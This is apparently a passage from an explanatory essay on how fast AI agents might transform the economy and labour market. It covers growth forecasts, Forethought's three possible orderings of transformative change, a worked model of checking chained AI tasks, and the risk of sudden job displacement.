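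These numbers are far from settled. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic", and their results have changed between drafts. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, but predicts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of such disagreement to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth.

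Forecasters who expect a much faster transition usually start their argument with AI research. In the AI 2027 scenario, agents take over the work of improving AI, and the improved agents then take over everything else. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold for several months within a decade without a large increase in computing power. He thought a researcher's job was about as messy as other remote work, and that more ideas would not help much without more computers to test them. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. That is well short of tenfold, but it makes his low probability harder to defend.

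### Which change comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order of these changes could matter as much as when they happen, because each one affects who has power and what tools people have to deal with the next. It outlines three paths.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and extremely capable agents arrive in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", agents take on increasingly large jobs in many industries, and people learn to manage them by trial and error. Some owners become enormously rich, while many workers lose their jobs. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate before it does much autonomous work. This could help governments understand the arrival of capable agents, or leave them more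 thoroughly misled.

Forethought's idea of "epistemics first" is something like infrastructure, built into the places where people already argue and make decisions. A long gap between good answers and dependable agents wouldn't necessarily produce that, since millions of people could ask chatbots separate questions without helping governments or companies decide any better.

The gap may also vary by type of work. Much AI research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, so agents could become dependable at it before they can manage a landscaper's tax return. A silent explosion could then happen despite a long lag in ordinary office work, and it would be easy to miss because employment and productivity figures would look much as they do now.

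Each path calls for different preparation. If a silent explosion is likely, Forethought recommends preparing beforehand to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. A turbocharged economy would need laws for handling autonomous agents and ways to prevent too much concentration of power. If epistemics comes first, people need to work out which AI tools they can trust. Forethought doubts that the silent explosion deserves most of the attention, since technology rarely advances in large leaps. It also suggests that people could change the order by investing early in useful decision tools.

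Even if AI raises growth slowly, its dangers could arrive sooner. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that improving an economy requires fixing nearly all its weak links, while a single weak link may be enough to damage it. An AI that is superb at software and mediocre at everything else would do little for GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

### Would a late arrival be a gentle one?

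Workers and firms may not have time to adjust to dependable agents, even if the agents take years to arrive. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can give AI a chain of consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. In this model, small improvements in AI may change nothing for a while, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the firm reorganises the work all at once.

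To see how strong the effect can be in a simple case, suppose that each step takes a person an hour, and that checking a result takes half an hour however many steps produced it. The AI gets each step right with probability *q*, and it repeats the whole chain at negligible cost whenever a result fails the check. A chain of *m* steps then needs 1/*q*^*m* checks on average, or 30/(*m* × *q*^*m*) minutes of human time per step.

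| AI's success rate per step | Best length of chain | Human time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 or 2 steps | 60 minutes |
| 70% | 3 steps | 29 minutes |
| 90% | 9 or 10 steps | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 100 steps | under 1 minute |

At 50% reliability, the AI saves no human time. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% cuts human time tenfold, because the firm can check one long chain instead of ten short ones. If the hazard rate is constant and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would make that improvement in about a year.

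Demirer and colleagues found patterns in AI use that fit their model. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and people use AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered. When someone prepares a lecture, the research, slides and examples follow one another, while a tutor has to respond to the student between steps. But the researchers used a GPT model to order each occupation's tasks, so this is weaker evidence than records of people at work.

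The O-ring model supports the same conclusion. A commenter on *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argued that a firm gains little from replacing one of a worker's twenty tasks, but a great deal from replacing the last one. Firms may therefore wait until AI can do nearly the whole job and then invest quickly. The commenter warned office workers that their value would keep rising and then suddenly disappear.

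Many occupations could reach that point at nearly the same time. An improved AI model is available to accountants, lawyers and programmers on the same day, whereas a threshing machine was useful only for farm work. Many of their employers already have accounts, security approvals and a budget for AI because they use it to answer questions. Replacing a chatbot with a dependable agent would be much quicker than installing the first computer. A longer wait could therefore make the change more sudden, because employers would have done more of the preparation by the time agents were good enough.

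Agents can also improve quickly. The best score on the *Remote Labor Index* rose from about 4% by March to 41% by November. In April, Tawil had cited the low March score as evidence for gradual change.

There are good reasons to expect a more gradual transition. Checking a hundred steps usually takes longer than checking one, and if checking time grew in proportion, longer chains would save nothing. Reorganising also takes time. The software company that told its engineers to double their output needed about nine months of AI use before individual developers came close. And if every firm wanted thousands of agents in the same month, there would not be enough chips, and prices would rise until some firms gave up.

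Tasks also differ in how reliable an agent must be before people stop checking its work. In the earlier cost example, the required success rate rose from 94% when a failure cost $2,000 to 99.99% when it cost $1 million. Based on METR's curve and the current pace of progress, agents would take a little over three years to improve from 94% to 99.99%. Vague goals, licensing rules and cautious insurers would spread adoption over an even longer period.

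The labour market could also be disrupted without much sign of it in the growth figures. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, infinitely productive machines take over cognitive work that earns half of all wages, yet GDP rises by less than a fifth. Three years is also quick for a change of this size. Electricity took decades to spread through factories, whereas agents might be able to do most of an accountant's work before a student who starts training today has qualified.
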